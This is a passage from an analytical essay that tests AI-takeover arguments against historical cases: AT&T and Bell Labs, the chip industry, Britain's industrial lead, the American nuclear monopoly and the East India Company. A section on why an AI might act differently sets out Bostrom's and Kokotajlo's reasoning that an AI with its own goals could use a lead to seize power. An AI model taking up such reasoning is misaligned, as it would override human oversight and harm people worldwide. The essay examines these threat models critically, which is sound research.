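In the 1960s and 1970s, companies complained that AT&T was shutting them out of the markets for long-distance service and telephone equipment. The Department of Justice sued again in 1974, under the part of the Sherman Antitrust Act that forbids monopolizing a market by unfair means. The Department of Defense again objected, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case by 1981, refused to drop it. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984.

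Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting by Bell's successors fell by 24%, or about 107 patents a year, though the number of important inventions held up. Other companies more than made up for the loss, and overall patenting in the technologies where Bell had been active rose by 19% compared with similar technologies, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. Industry spending on research also rose, which suggests that companies weren't just filing more patents for the same amount of research.

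So the government stopped AT&T twice, first from expanding into new industries and then from controlling its old one. AT&T might have grown much larger if it had been free to keep the transistor and enter computing, but it started with at most 2% of one country's economy. Antitrust law also cannot be the main reason that other inventive firms stop growing, because most run into other limits first. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, the AT&T breakup was the only time in a century that the US had broken up a monopolist under that part of the law.

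### Most of the gains go to other people

An inventor normally keeps only a small part of what an invention is worth. Customers gain when the price is lower than what the product is worth to them, and competitors gain when they copy it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that inventors in American business since the Second World War have kept about 2.2% of the total gain, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They keep about 7% at first, and that share shrinks over time.

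Nordhaus used this to question the technology boom of the late 1990s. On generous assumptions about productivity, the rise in the share prices of "new economy" firms would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations. The historical average was about a fortieth of that. A firm that hid a method and used it only in its own factories might keep far more of the gains than average. But, as Hanson pointed out, it would then have only its own small business to use the method on.

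Other firms also gain from a company's research. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated two effects of one firm's research on another, which are giving it useful knowledge and taking away its customers. To isolate cause and effect, the study used changes in state and federal tax breaks that made research cheaper for some firms for reasons unrelated to how promising their ideas were. The benefits of shared knowledge were larger than the harm to competitors, and the total return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

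*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns on an extra dollar of research had risen from about three to four. That implies a private share of about a quarter, much larger than Nordhaus's 2.2%, but Nordhaus counts the gains to buyers over an innovation's life, while the spillover studies measure effects on firms.

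A firm can beat any particular rival despite spillovers, since each rival may receive only a small share of the benefit. Spillovers matter more if the firm is trying to outgrow everyone else combined. If each dollar the firm gains from research comes with a dollar or more for the rest of the economy, the research also helps the rest of the world keep up.

### Managers take time to train

Even a firm that kept all its gains would have trouble using them to grow quickly. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that expansion needs managers who know the firm and have learned to work together. A firm can hire new managers, but the existing ones have to train them, which leaves less time to plan further expansion. If each experienced manager could train one newcomer every five years, management could grow by at most 15% a year.

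This limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become. A firm that began with 1% of an economy growing at 3% a year, and somehow kept growing at 15%, would match the entire economy in about 42 years. So Penrose's argument explains why rivals and governments usually have time to react. It doesn't explain why the growth ends. (It would also lose much of its force if a firm could copy its experienced workers, as a firm with capable AI might.)

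Ronald Coase offered a reason why firms don't grow without limit in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Firms exist because it is often cheaper to have employees work under a manager's direction than to buy everything through separate deals on the market. But as a firm takes on more activities, directing them gets harder and managers make more mistakes. Coase argued that a firm grows until organizing one more activity inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

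AT&T offers suggestive evidence for this. A government investigation in the 1930s found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used fewer than half of the inventions. When the break-up let the regional companies choose their suppliers, the share of equipment they bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Apparently, making nearly everything inside the group had not always been the best choice. A monopoly could survive that kind of waste, but it would seriously handicap a company trying to outproduce the world.

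### Research needs more and more people

Reinvested profits also buy less progress over time. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They counted "effective researchers", the number of people the whole chip research budget could have hired at researchers' wages.

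Chips kept improving at roughly 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold. Each percentage gain therefore took 18 times as much research, which in Bostrom's terms is an 18-fold rise in recalcitrance. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* estimates that research productivity for chips fell 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The study found similar declines elsewhere. For example, research on corn and soybean yields grew at least sixfold, but yields rose no faster.

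In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy accepts that chip researchers now have goals besides fitting more transistors onto chips, but he doubts that this explains such a large fall in measured research productivity. For research to be as productive as ever, the share of chip research devoted to density would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. He also notes that cotton and wheat were exceptions, with long periods in which steady research effort produced steady growth in yields.

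Clancy discusses a second objection, that steady progress looks slower when measured as a percentage. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10% to a collection of ten recipes but only 1% to a collection of a hundred, despite being just as productive. The usual reply is that researchers' tools improve along with the economy. Common growth models therefore predict that a fixed number of researchers with ever better equipment could keep up a constant percentage rate, but the evidence goes against this.

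*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. It finds that American firms now get more patents for a given amount of research, but that their growth has declined after accounting for growth in their patents. If the paper is right, a firm hoping to grow without limit would still have trouble, because extra ideas do not help it pull ahead if growth is still getting harder to achieve.

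### The chip industry improved its own tools

Chips are a good test of whether feedback leads to a takeover, because each generation helps engineers design the next. Customers created a second loop, since better transistors made pocket radios and compact computers possible, and sales of those products gave companies a reason to improve transistors again. No chip company came close to taking over the world, even though growth of 35% a year for half a century multiplies the starting figure more than three million times.

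The 18-fold increase in research effort helps explain why. Chip engineers had far better computers in the 2010s than in the 1970s. If those tools had offset the growing difficulty of the work, a constant number of engineers could have kept up the pace. Instead, the industry had to keep adding people, and it paid for them by selling chips to customers all over the world. Better chips did help engineers design the next ones, but not enough to sustain the growth without more and more help from outside.

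People still did much of the thinking in that loop, so it doesn't show what would happen if software did the research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automated researchers might increase output by far more than rising difficulty reduces it, though it is unclear whether AI research is already slowing in this way.

The gains from better chips also spread widely. A company that made a faster processor sold it to almost anyone who would pay, including engineers who worked for its competitors. No company owned the whole loop, either. Today Nvidia designs chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and design software from other firms. If Nvidia kept its best chips for itself, it would lose the sales that pay for the next generation, and it would still need suppliers who also work for its rivals.

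## Britain in the Industrial Revolution

A country can hold more of a self-improving industry than a company can. Between about 1770 and 1840 Britain had coal mines, ironworks, engine builders and cotton mills, and progress in one often helped the others. Its government also tried for more than a century to stop machines, and the workers who understood them, from leaving. By 1870 Britain had the second-highest output per head in the world, after Australia, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). Yet it produced less than a tenth of the world's output.

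### Britain's share of the world economy

The most widely used estimates put the United Kingdom's share of world output at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.1% in 1870. The share then fell to 8.3% in 1913 and 6.5% in 1950.

Tom Davidson writes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A footnote gives the period as 1500 to 1900, and a rise from 1% to 8% between those dates is about right. But most of that period came before the Industrial Revolution. The share roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870 and nearly doubled between 1820 and 1870. Davidson uses the eightfold figure to suggest that a lead in AI could take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%. With a threefold rise, the same calculation gives about half.

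These figures exclude Britain's colonies. India, which Britain ruled by 1870, produced another 12.2% of world output that year. But India had produced 24.4% in 1700, so the two countries' combined share fell from 27% to 21%. Britain came to control more of the world's output by taking over existing economies, and the territory it ruled did not outgrow the rest of the world.

Britain's lead was much larger in manufacturing, as these shares of the world total from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* show:

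| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Another set of estimates, reproduced by Fordham University, puts Britain's share of world industrial production at 31.8% in 1870 and 14.0% in 1913. The two series differ on the height of the peak, but both show a steep fall after it. Britain's lead was even larger in the newest industries. The economic historian C. Knick Harley (2013), in *British and European Industrialization*, cites an estimate that British factories made about two-thirds of the world's output in those industries by the 1850s.

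### From coal to railways

The feedback began with coal, which the British had burned in homes and workshops since at least the seventeenth century. Deep mines fill with water, and early in the eighteenth century Thomas Newcomen built a coal-burning steam engine that could pump them dry, so coal helped miners dig more coal. James Watt patented a more efficient engine in 1769, and later versions also drove machinery.

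Iron production improved next. Britain had been importing nearly 60% of its wrought iron, mainly from Sweden and Russia, which had plenty of timber for charcoal. Then Henry Cort found a way to make it on a large scale with coal, which gave builders of engines and machines a cheap supply at home. Cotton mills bought so many machines that specialist firms grew up to make them, and these firms developed further improvements. Better machine tools cut more accurate parts for engines and for the next machine tools.

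Railways connected these industries by using engines and iron and by making it cheaper to move coal and other goods. In the late 1840s, they used a little over a quarter of the iron Britain produced.

This loop was real but slow. Steam engines made little difference outside pumping until the 1830s, some 60 years after Watt's patent. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* estimates that British output per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Total output grew faster because the population was also rising. From 1820 to 1870 it grew by about 2% a year, while the rest of the world's output grew by a little over 0.8%. If Britain had kept that lead in growth after 1870, it would have needed about another 190 years to produce half of the world's output.

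One reason is that the famous industries were a small part of the economy, so even huge gains in cotton spinning could raise total output only modestly. Harley adds that Britain had little or no lead over France and Germany in output per industrial worker. It was richer largely because its farms were more productive, and they had pulled ahead before the Industrial Revolution.

Nobody ran the loop, either. It passed through many separate firms, and competition between them quickly turned lower costs into lower prices. By the early nineteenth century, coarse cotton yarn cost about a third of what it had 50 years before. Foreign buyers paid less too, and the industry could not have grown so large without them. Britain exported about 45% of its manufactures in 1801. Cotton mills imported their raw material and, for most of the nineteenth century, sold about two-thirds of their output abroad.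 In the late 1840s, about 40% of Britain's railway iron went abroad, where it helped other countries build their own networks.

### The bans and how people got around them

Parliament tried to keep the technology in Britain. An act of 1696 prohibited the export of machines for knitting stockings, and an act of 1718 made it illegal for skilled workers to take their trades abroad. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists at least eight more acts between 1749 and 1799, which extended the bans to cotton machinery, metalworking tools, glassmaking and the recruitment of coal miners. Parliament passed some of these laws in response to particular people. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, John Holker, a Catholic exile from near Manchester, spent decades gathering samples and tools for the French government and luring English workmen to France.

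A worker could memorize even the most valuable technology and take it abroad. Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship with Jedediah Strutt, a pioneer of cotton spinning in Derbyshire, and memorized the machine designs. He emigrated to the United States at 21, and Moses Brown of Providence, Rhode Island, hired him to build a working set. The mill that followed at Pawtucket in 1793 was the first in America to spin cotton by water power on Richard Arkwright's system, 24 years after Arkwright patented his machine.

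William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, did much the same for what is now Belgium. In 1799 the cloth manufacturer Iwan Simonis hired him to build spinning machines in Verviers. Cockerill's son John later founded an ironworks that became one of the country's best-known industrial companies. Lieven Bauwens of Ghent went to Britain, came back with a spinning machine and workers to run it, and opened mills in Paris and Ghent in 1798 and 1799.

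Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824. The Board of Trade began to license some machinery exports, and in 1843 Parliament repealed the remaining bans. According to Hansard's record of the Commons debate of 10 August 1843, William Gladstone, who proposed the repeal, thought the law useless because exporters took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. When customs officers seized some of the parts, nobody else wanted them, so the owners often bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them. In Hansard's record of the Lords debate of 21 August 1843, the Earl of Dalhousie quoted a witness who said that he could export Edinburgh Castle in this way. Smugglers could also insure their machines against seizure, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's research.

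Gladstone also argued that even when the ban worked, it hardly hurt foreign manufacturers. Machinery made up about 5% of the cost of the goods it produced, so more expensive machines raised manufacturers' costs by half a percent at most. Meanwhile the ban was creating a rival industry in Belgium, whose machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was an exceptional year.

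The Earl of Stanhope, who wanted to keep the ban, pointed out a contradiction in the government's case. If the ban stopped nothing, repealing it could hardly bring British machine makers many new orders. The machine makers themselves expected at least £300,000 of orders if the law changed and no more than a tenth of that if it didn't, so the ban did reduce British sales. But it did not keep machines away from foreign manufacturers, who could buy Belgian ones.

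### How long the lead lasted

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how industrialized each country was per head of population. His figures, which Macmillan reproduces, set Britain in 1900 at 100:

| | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 25 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| Belgium | 10 | 14 | 28 | 43 | 56 | 88 |
| United States | 9 | 14 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |
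| Germany | 8 | 9 | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |

Belgium reached Britain's 1830 level in the 1850s, the United States in the 1860s and Germany in 1880. Britain thus led Belgium by roughly 25 years, the United States by 35 and Germany by 50. All three reached Britain's 1860 level 35 to 45 years after Britain did. Britain's lead over Belgium had therefore grown, even though Belgium had had British machines and mechanics since 1799.

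So costs and British competition, rather than secrecy, kept other countries behind. Harley points out that the new machines saved labor by burning fuel, which was profitable in Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap. Where labor was cheap and fuel expensive, the same machine could lose money. The low prices of British goods also discouraged producers elsewhere from mechanizing. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* tests this using the Napoleonic Wars, which cut some parts of the French Empire off from British trade more than others. The better protected regions built more mechanized spinning capacity, and they still had more of the industry long after the wars. The wars also helped Britain, whose firms gained 20 years of experience with the new machines while most continental rivals had little access to them.

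Once other countries were ready to industrialize, they did so quickly. British makers supplied 48 of the first 51 locomotives that Prussian railways bought between 1838 and 1841, but German firms later took over almost the whole market. The United States passed Britain in total manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and per head between 1900 and 1913. Germany passed Britain in total industrial production by 1913, though not per head. Belgium was still behind Britain per head in 1913 but was closing the gap.

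Copying was only part of the reason. The population of the United States grew about tenfold between 1820 and 1913, to more than twice Britain's. Broadberry attributes much of the American and German success to workers leaving farms, which British workers had done earlier.

### Would a longer lead have been enough?

One reading of this history is that even a large lead disappears as technology spreads. Britain had a head start of decades, laws to protect it, and an ocean or a channel between itself and its competitors, yet two countries overtook it within about a century. This reading is convincing when applied to Britain's main rivals.

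This argument is much less convincing for the rest of the world. On Bairoch's measure, India fell from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913, and China from 8 to 3. Mali's output per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. European powers colonized most of Africa and much of Asia before people there could catch up, although Britain began its conquest of India before it had many factories. The industrial lead lasted long enough for conquest, but several countries shared it, so a single conqueror would also have had to defeat the other industrial powers.

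The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a country with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have taken over the world. He infers this from his claim that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. He says he is no historian but feels fairly confident. His evidence is that new warships and aircraft made old ones helpless, that small advanced countries regularly beat huge empires, and that any great power of 1910 could have taken Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

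The claim is more plausible for some periods than for others. Kokotajlo imagines the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910, with tanks and bombers against armies that had neither, and Germany would probably win most of the battles. But 30 years made much less difference early in the Industrial Revolution. Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar in 1805, HMS *Victory*, was 40 years old. Even a country that could sink every enemy fleet might not be able to occupy every other country. The colonial wars are weak evidence that a 30-year lead is enough, because the losers were usually much further behind.

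Kokotajlo's claim is a reasonable guess, but history has not tested it, because no great power had a 30-year lead over the others in weapons. In the middle of the nineteenth century, Britain was roughly 25 to 50 years ahead of Belgium, the United States and Germany in industry per head, and it could not have conquered them all. But weapons spread faster than factories did. France launched the first seagoing ironclad warship in 1859, and Britain launched its own the next year.

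Kokotajlo accepts that Britain tried to hoard its inventions and failed, but he answers that a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project would. Slater's career supports at least the claim about economies. To run their machines, Britain's mills had to teach large numbers of people how they worked, and any of those people could take that knowledge abroad.

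## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb, leaked less than Britain's cotton mills did. Soviet spies worked inside it, but as Kokotajlo points out, the Soviet Union still took four years longer to build its own bomb. The United States tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city. It did not take over the world, and for most of that time it probably could not have.

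### A project that outweighed the rest of its field

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about 15 times the original estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its peak year it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of national output. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the same share of output today would be about $122 billion. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its height, most of them construction workers and plant operators.

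Bostrom cites the Manhattan Project as a rare example of a single project with more relevant ability than the rest of the world combined. It brought a large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, New Mexico. Hanson's objection that everyone else is trying just as hard is weak here, because Germany's bomb project stayed small and the Soviet Union was fighting off an invasion. The project also made its own scarcest inputs, enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State. It still needed physics that scientists in several countries had published before the war, help from Britain and Canada, and supplies from the world's largest economy.

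In a reply to Bostrom that Grace published with her notes on his chapter, Christiano argued that small groups usually sell a new technology except in war, when the harm from arming an enemy may outweigh the income. The American bomb project did not have to choose between keeping its technology and selling it, because the government was its only customer. In 1946 Congress ended the sharing of the technology even with Britain and Canada.

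### What the bombs could have done

The Department of Energy has since published the size of the American stockpile in each year. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, an outside estimate from the Natural Resources Defense Council, gives higher numbers:

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| Outside estimate | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

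By the official count, the United States built 123 bombs in 1949, the year its monopoly ended. These made up most of its stockpile at the end of that year.

The early bombs were not ready to use. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that the military lacked the teams to assemble the few bombs it had, and that its planners thought they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. When President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, a witness thought he "looked grim and gray." Secrecy hid the shortage from almost everyone else. In January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the new chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee, said he did not know how many bombs the country had, according to *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010).

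Delivering the bombs was another problem. According to Fandom's military history wiki, 46 B-29 bombers had the modifications needed to carry them, and another 19 were on order. A B-29 could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so any attack depended on bases in countries such as Britain.

In May 1949 six officers gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff a secret assessment of a plan to bomb 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, because another study covered the chances of that. On that generous assumption, it estimated that the attack would temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, and could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure 4 million more.

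The officers did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought bombing would make most of its people more united and more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would weaken them later. The officers still recommended preparing to use the bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. The Air Force's next plan covered 123 target areas, but the Air Force had enough information to strike only 60 of them and would have had to send reconnaissance flights over the rest first.

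Grace's reading group argued over whether the monopoly amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. One participant thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, replaced them quickly and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, and that Stalin might have responded by taking the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group would have found it hard to do the same. The Manhattan Project, for example, had no air force or overseas bases of its own.

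The assessment of May 1949 supports the skeptics, at least for the arsenal that existed. Bostrom claims only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to achieve one. The second possibility is more plausible. The country cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947 and built few bombs in those years. It had 841 bombs by 1952, so an all-out effort from the start could probably have produced a much larger arsenal before 1949. American leaders also thought they had more time. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

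### Why the United States did not press its lead

The American government first tried to settle the matter by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan under which an international agency would control nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The United States would eventually give up its bombs, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

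Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been easy to outvote. The Americans also wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviets wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the plan effectively ended there, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

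Some prominent people wanted to use force or the threat of it against the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, mainly favored a threat, which he hoped would make Soviet leaders accept international control, but he was prepared for war if they refused. The mathematician John von Neumann, a creator of game theory, favored striking first. According to an account in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he was confident that spies had obtained many details of the bomb's design, so he thought the Soviet Union would eventually build its own arsenal. He believed that war would then be inevitable, and that striking Moscow first would prevent a more destructive war later. The war he predicted did not happen, even though both countries went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons.

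One participant in the same discussion thought that the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but wanted to hear from someone who knew the history better. Another, who replied with the account of von Neumann's views, guessed that the United States held back because killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable.

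The record partly supports that guess. Truman told advisers in 1948 that the bomb killed women and children and that they must not treat it as an ordinary weapon. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper for his National Security Council, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. But NSC-68 also said that such an attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. Moral restraint and military weakness both discouraged an attack, and no president had to turn down an easy and certain victory, so it is hard to tell how much the moral restraint mattered.

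### Why an AI might act differently

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI with such a lead would be more likely than a state to use it. A state usually won't risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold, because it values what it has more than what it might add. An AI's goals might not have such diminishing returns. People also follow moral rules, settle for results that are good enough, and hesitate before irreversible acts whose consequences they can't foresee. An AI might have no such rules and might foresee the consequences better.

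People who seize power together also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 take over and shut out the other 40, 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom argues that an AI acting as a single agent would not have this problem.

His last reason is that a large enough lead makes domination easy. He imagines a country that could disarm all others by pressing a button, without killing anyone. Leaders who would never bomb 70 cities might press it. This is perhaps his strongest reason, because it assumes nothing about what an AI wants and applies equally to the people in charge of one. His other reasons depend on the AI's goals and on whether its many copies would act as one.

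Kokotajlo doubts that a human group would take over the world and worries more that an AI with its own goals would. He thinks a company that kept control of its AI might refrain from taking over and use its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects. This would resemble the Baruch Plan, but the company might not need a rival's consent, as the United States needed Stalin's.

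### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union learned about the bomb from spies and from the American government. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviets learned the most important fact, that a bomb would work, from the bombing of Hiroshima that August. Later that month the United States published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, which explained in general terms how the project had made the bomb's materials. The Soviets printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

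The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American one. Soviet physicists had their own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, but Soviet leaders preferred one that had already worked, and the physicists did not test theirs until 1951. Even with a copied design, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, purify graphite, and build reactors and a plutonium plant, partly with prison labor. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved them one to two years. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly from four years to five or six.

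Britain's experience also suggests that the need to build factories slowed bomb programs more than a lack of knowledge did. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home what they learned, but Britain started its program later than the Soviet Union and put far less into it. It did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviets. A follower with enough computers could run a stolen AI model at once, so stealing one might save much more time than stealing bomb secrets did.

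### A lead that did not feed itself

Bostrom compares the fission bomb with five other technology races between the superpowers. The second country was 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union was first with satellites and human spaceflight. Leads used to last much longer. China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years. Ideas that need no factories can also stay secret. British government cryptographers knew the main methods of public-key encryption several years before academics published them.

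Bostrom concludes that the leader in an important technology project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest competitor. This lead is longer than a fast takeoff, which would last minutes to days, so the first project to begin one would probably finish before any other started. In a slow takeoff lasting decades, several projects would probably advance together.

The American nuclear lead over the Soviet Union stayed about the same size for years. Fermi's pile started up in December 1942, and the first Soviet reactor followed in December 1946. The Soviets were also four years behind with the fission bomb and three years behind with the hydrogen bomb. A bomb could not design or manufacture other bombs. It helped with only one later step, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. The weapons program grew only as fast as the government paid for plants and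 people.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence with that of the atomic bomb. The comparison is weakest on what an early lead makes possible. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead in AI could widen quickly once one side automates AI research, and that the leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects.

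Bostrom imagines a project that needs nine months to get from human-level AI to crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, with its nearest rival six months behind. The leader becomes superintelligent in month 12, three months before its rival reaches crossover. The lead stays at six months, much shorter than the American lead in 1945, but by month 12 the difference in ability could be enormous. This assumes that progress speeds up sharply after crossover. Otherwise, the rival would still be six months behind but not hopelessly outmatched.

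## The East India Company: one company that conquered a subcontinent

London merchants set up the East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices and textiles. By the mid-1850s, it governed two-thirds of the Indian subcontinent and more than 100 million people. Unlike the United States in 1945, it had few weapons that its rivals lacked. It is probably the strongest example of an organization whose growth enabled further growth until it ruled other people's countries. But it grew mostly by capturing wealth that others already produced, which has different limits from growth through invention.

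### How conquest paid for more conquest

The Company's armies began as a handful of guards at its trading posts, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. They started to grow in the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. At this stage the Company paid for soldiers out of trading profits and loans.

In 1757 the Company went to war with the Nawab (ruler) of Bengal, India's richest province. About 3,000 Company troops defeated an army of about 50,000 at Plassey. Mir Jafar, one of the Nawab's commanders, had changed sides, so the battle was less unequal than it sounds. Some of Bengal's bankers had also sided with the Company and paid it more than £4 million to remove the Nawab, according to the Lowy Institute's review of a history by William Dalrymple. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010), the economic historian Tirthankar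 Roy quotes an Indian scholar who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle." Mir Jafar became Nawab and owed his position to the Company.

In 1764 about 7,000 Company troops beat nearly 40,000 men at Buxar. The next year the Mughal emperor, who by then had little power, granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighboring Bihar and Orissa. The Company could now pay soldiers with tax money, and the soldiers could protect the tax collectors and conquer more land to tax. The historian Douglas Peers, in *Between Mars and Mammon*, calls this "military fiscalism."

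The Company also raised more revenue from the land it already held. It gave Bengal's landlords secure property rights that they could sell, but it auctioned off their estates if they didn't pay their taxes. Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million to more than £5 million within 25 years of the takeover. Roy attributes the whole increase to greater pressure on the landlords, since the land produced no more than before.

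Some Indian rulers also paid for the Company's troops, through "subsidiary alliances" in which the Company defended them in return. The South African Military History Society describes these payments as the alliances' main advantage for the Company. Around 1790, Awadh, the second-richest region, was spending about three-quarters of its revenue on these payments. They helped bankrupt its ruler, who then depended even more on the Company's army.

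The combined result was steady growth for almost a century:

| | 1763–65 | 1800–05 | 1818–24 | 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue in India | £3 million | £8 million | £13 million | £21–27 million |
| Soldiers | 18,000 | 155,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 at its peak |
| Territory | Ports, then Bengal, Bihar and Orissa | Also Delhi and parts of the south | Also most Maratha lands | Two-thirds of the subcontinent |

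The revenue figures are Roy's. His summary gives £21 million for 1853, but his figures for the provinces add up to about £27 million. The first two troop counts come from an encyclopedia entry, *Indian Army*, and the third from NIOS, an Indian schools institute.

The Company's army seems to have outnumbered Britain's in the decades after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain cut its regular army to 91,000 by 1838, according to UK Parliament, while Peers puts all the forces in British India at well over 200,000. Even Roy's much lower count of 130,000 for the Company's standing army in 1832 would make it the larger of the two. A popular claim, repeated in the Lowy Institute's review, is that the Company already had nearly 200,000 soldiers in 1803, twice as many as the British army. The claim fits the later decades better, because the counts in the table make that number look too high for 1803, and Britain's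 own army was also growing at the time, reaching 250,000 in 1813.

This loop was slower than its outcome suggests. Revenue grew by between 2.2% and 2.5% a year from 1764 to 1853, doubling about every 30 years, before adjusting for changes in prices. The loop also barely paid for itself. In 1796–97 the army used up 81% of revenue, and the Company's debt rose from 120% of a year's revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809. The Company borrowed from the society it was conquering, raising about 90% of its war finance in India.

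### Why its rivals lost

The Company conquered a divided India. The Mughal Empire began to break up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, and the states that replaced it fought each other for revenue. At Panipat in 1761, an Afghan-led alliance crushed the Marathas, a group of allied states based in western India. The Marathas and Hyderabad later joined the Company against Mysore, the main power in the south, and the Company then conquered most of the Marathas' land.

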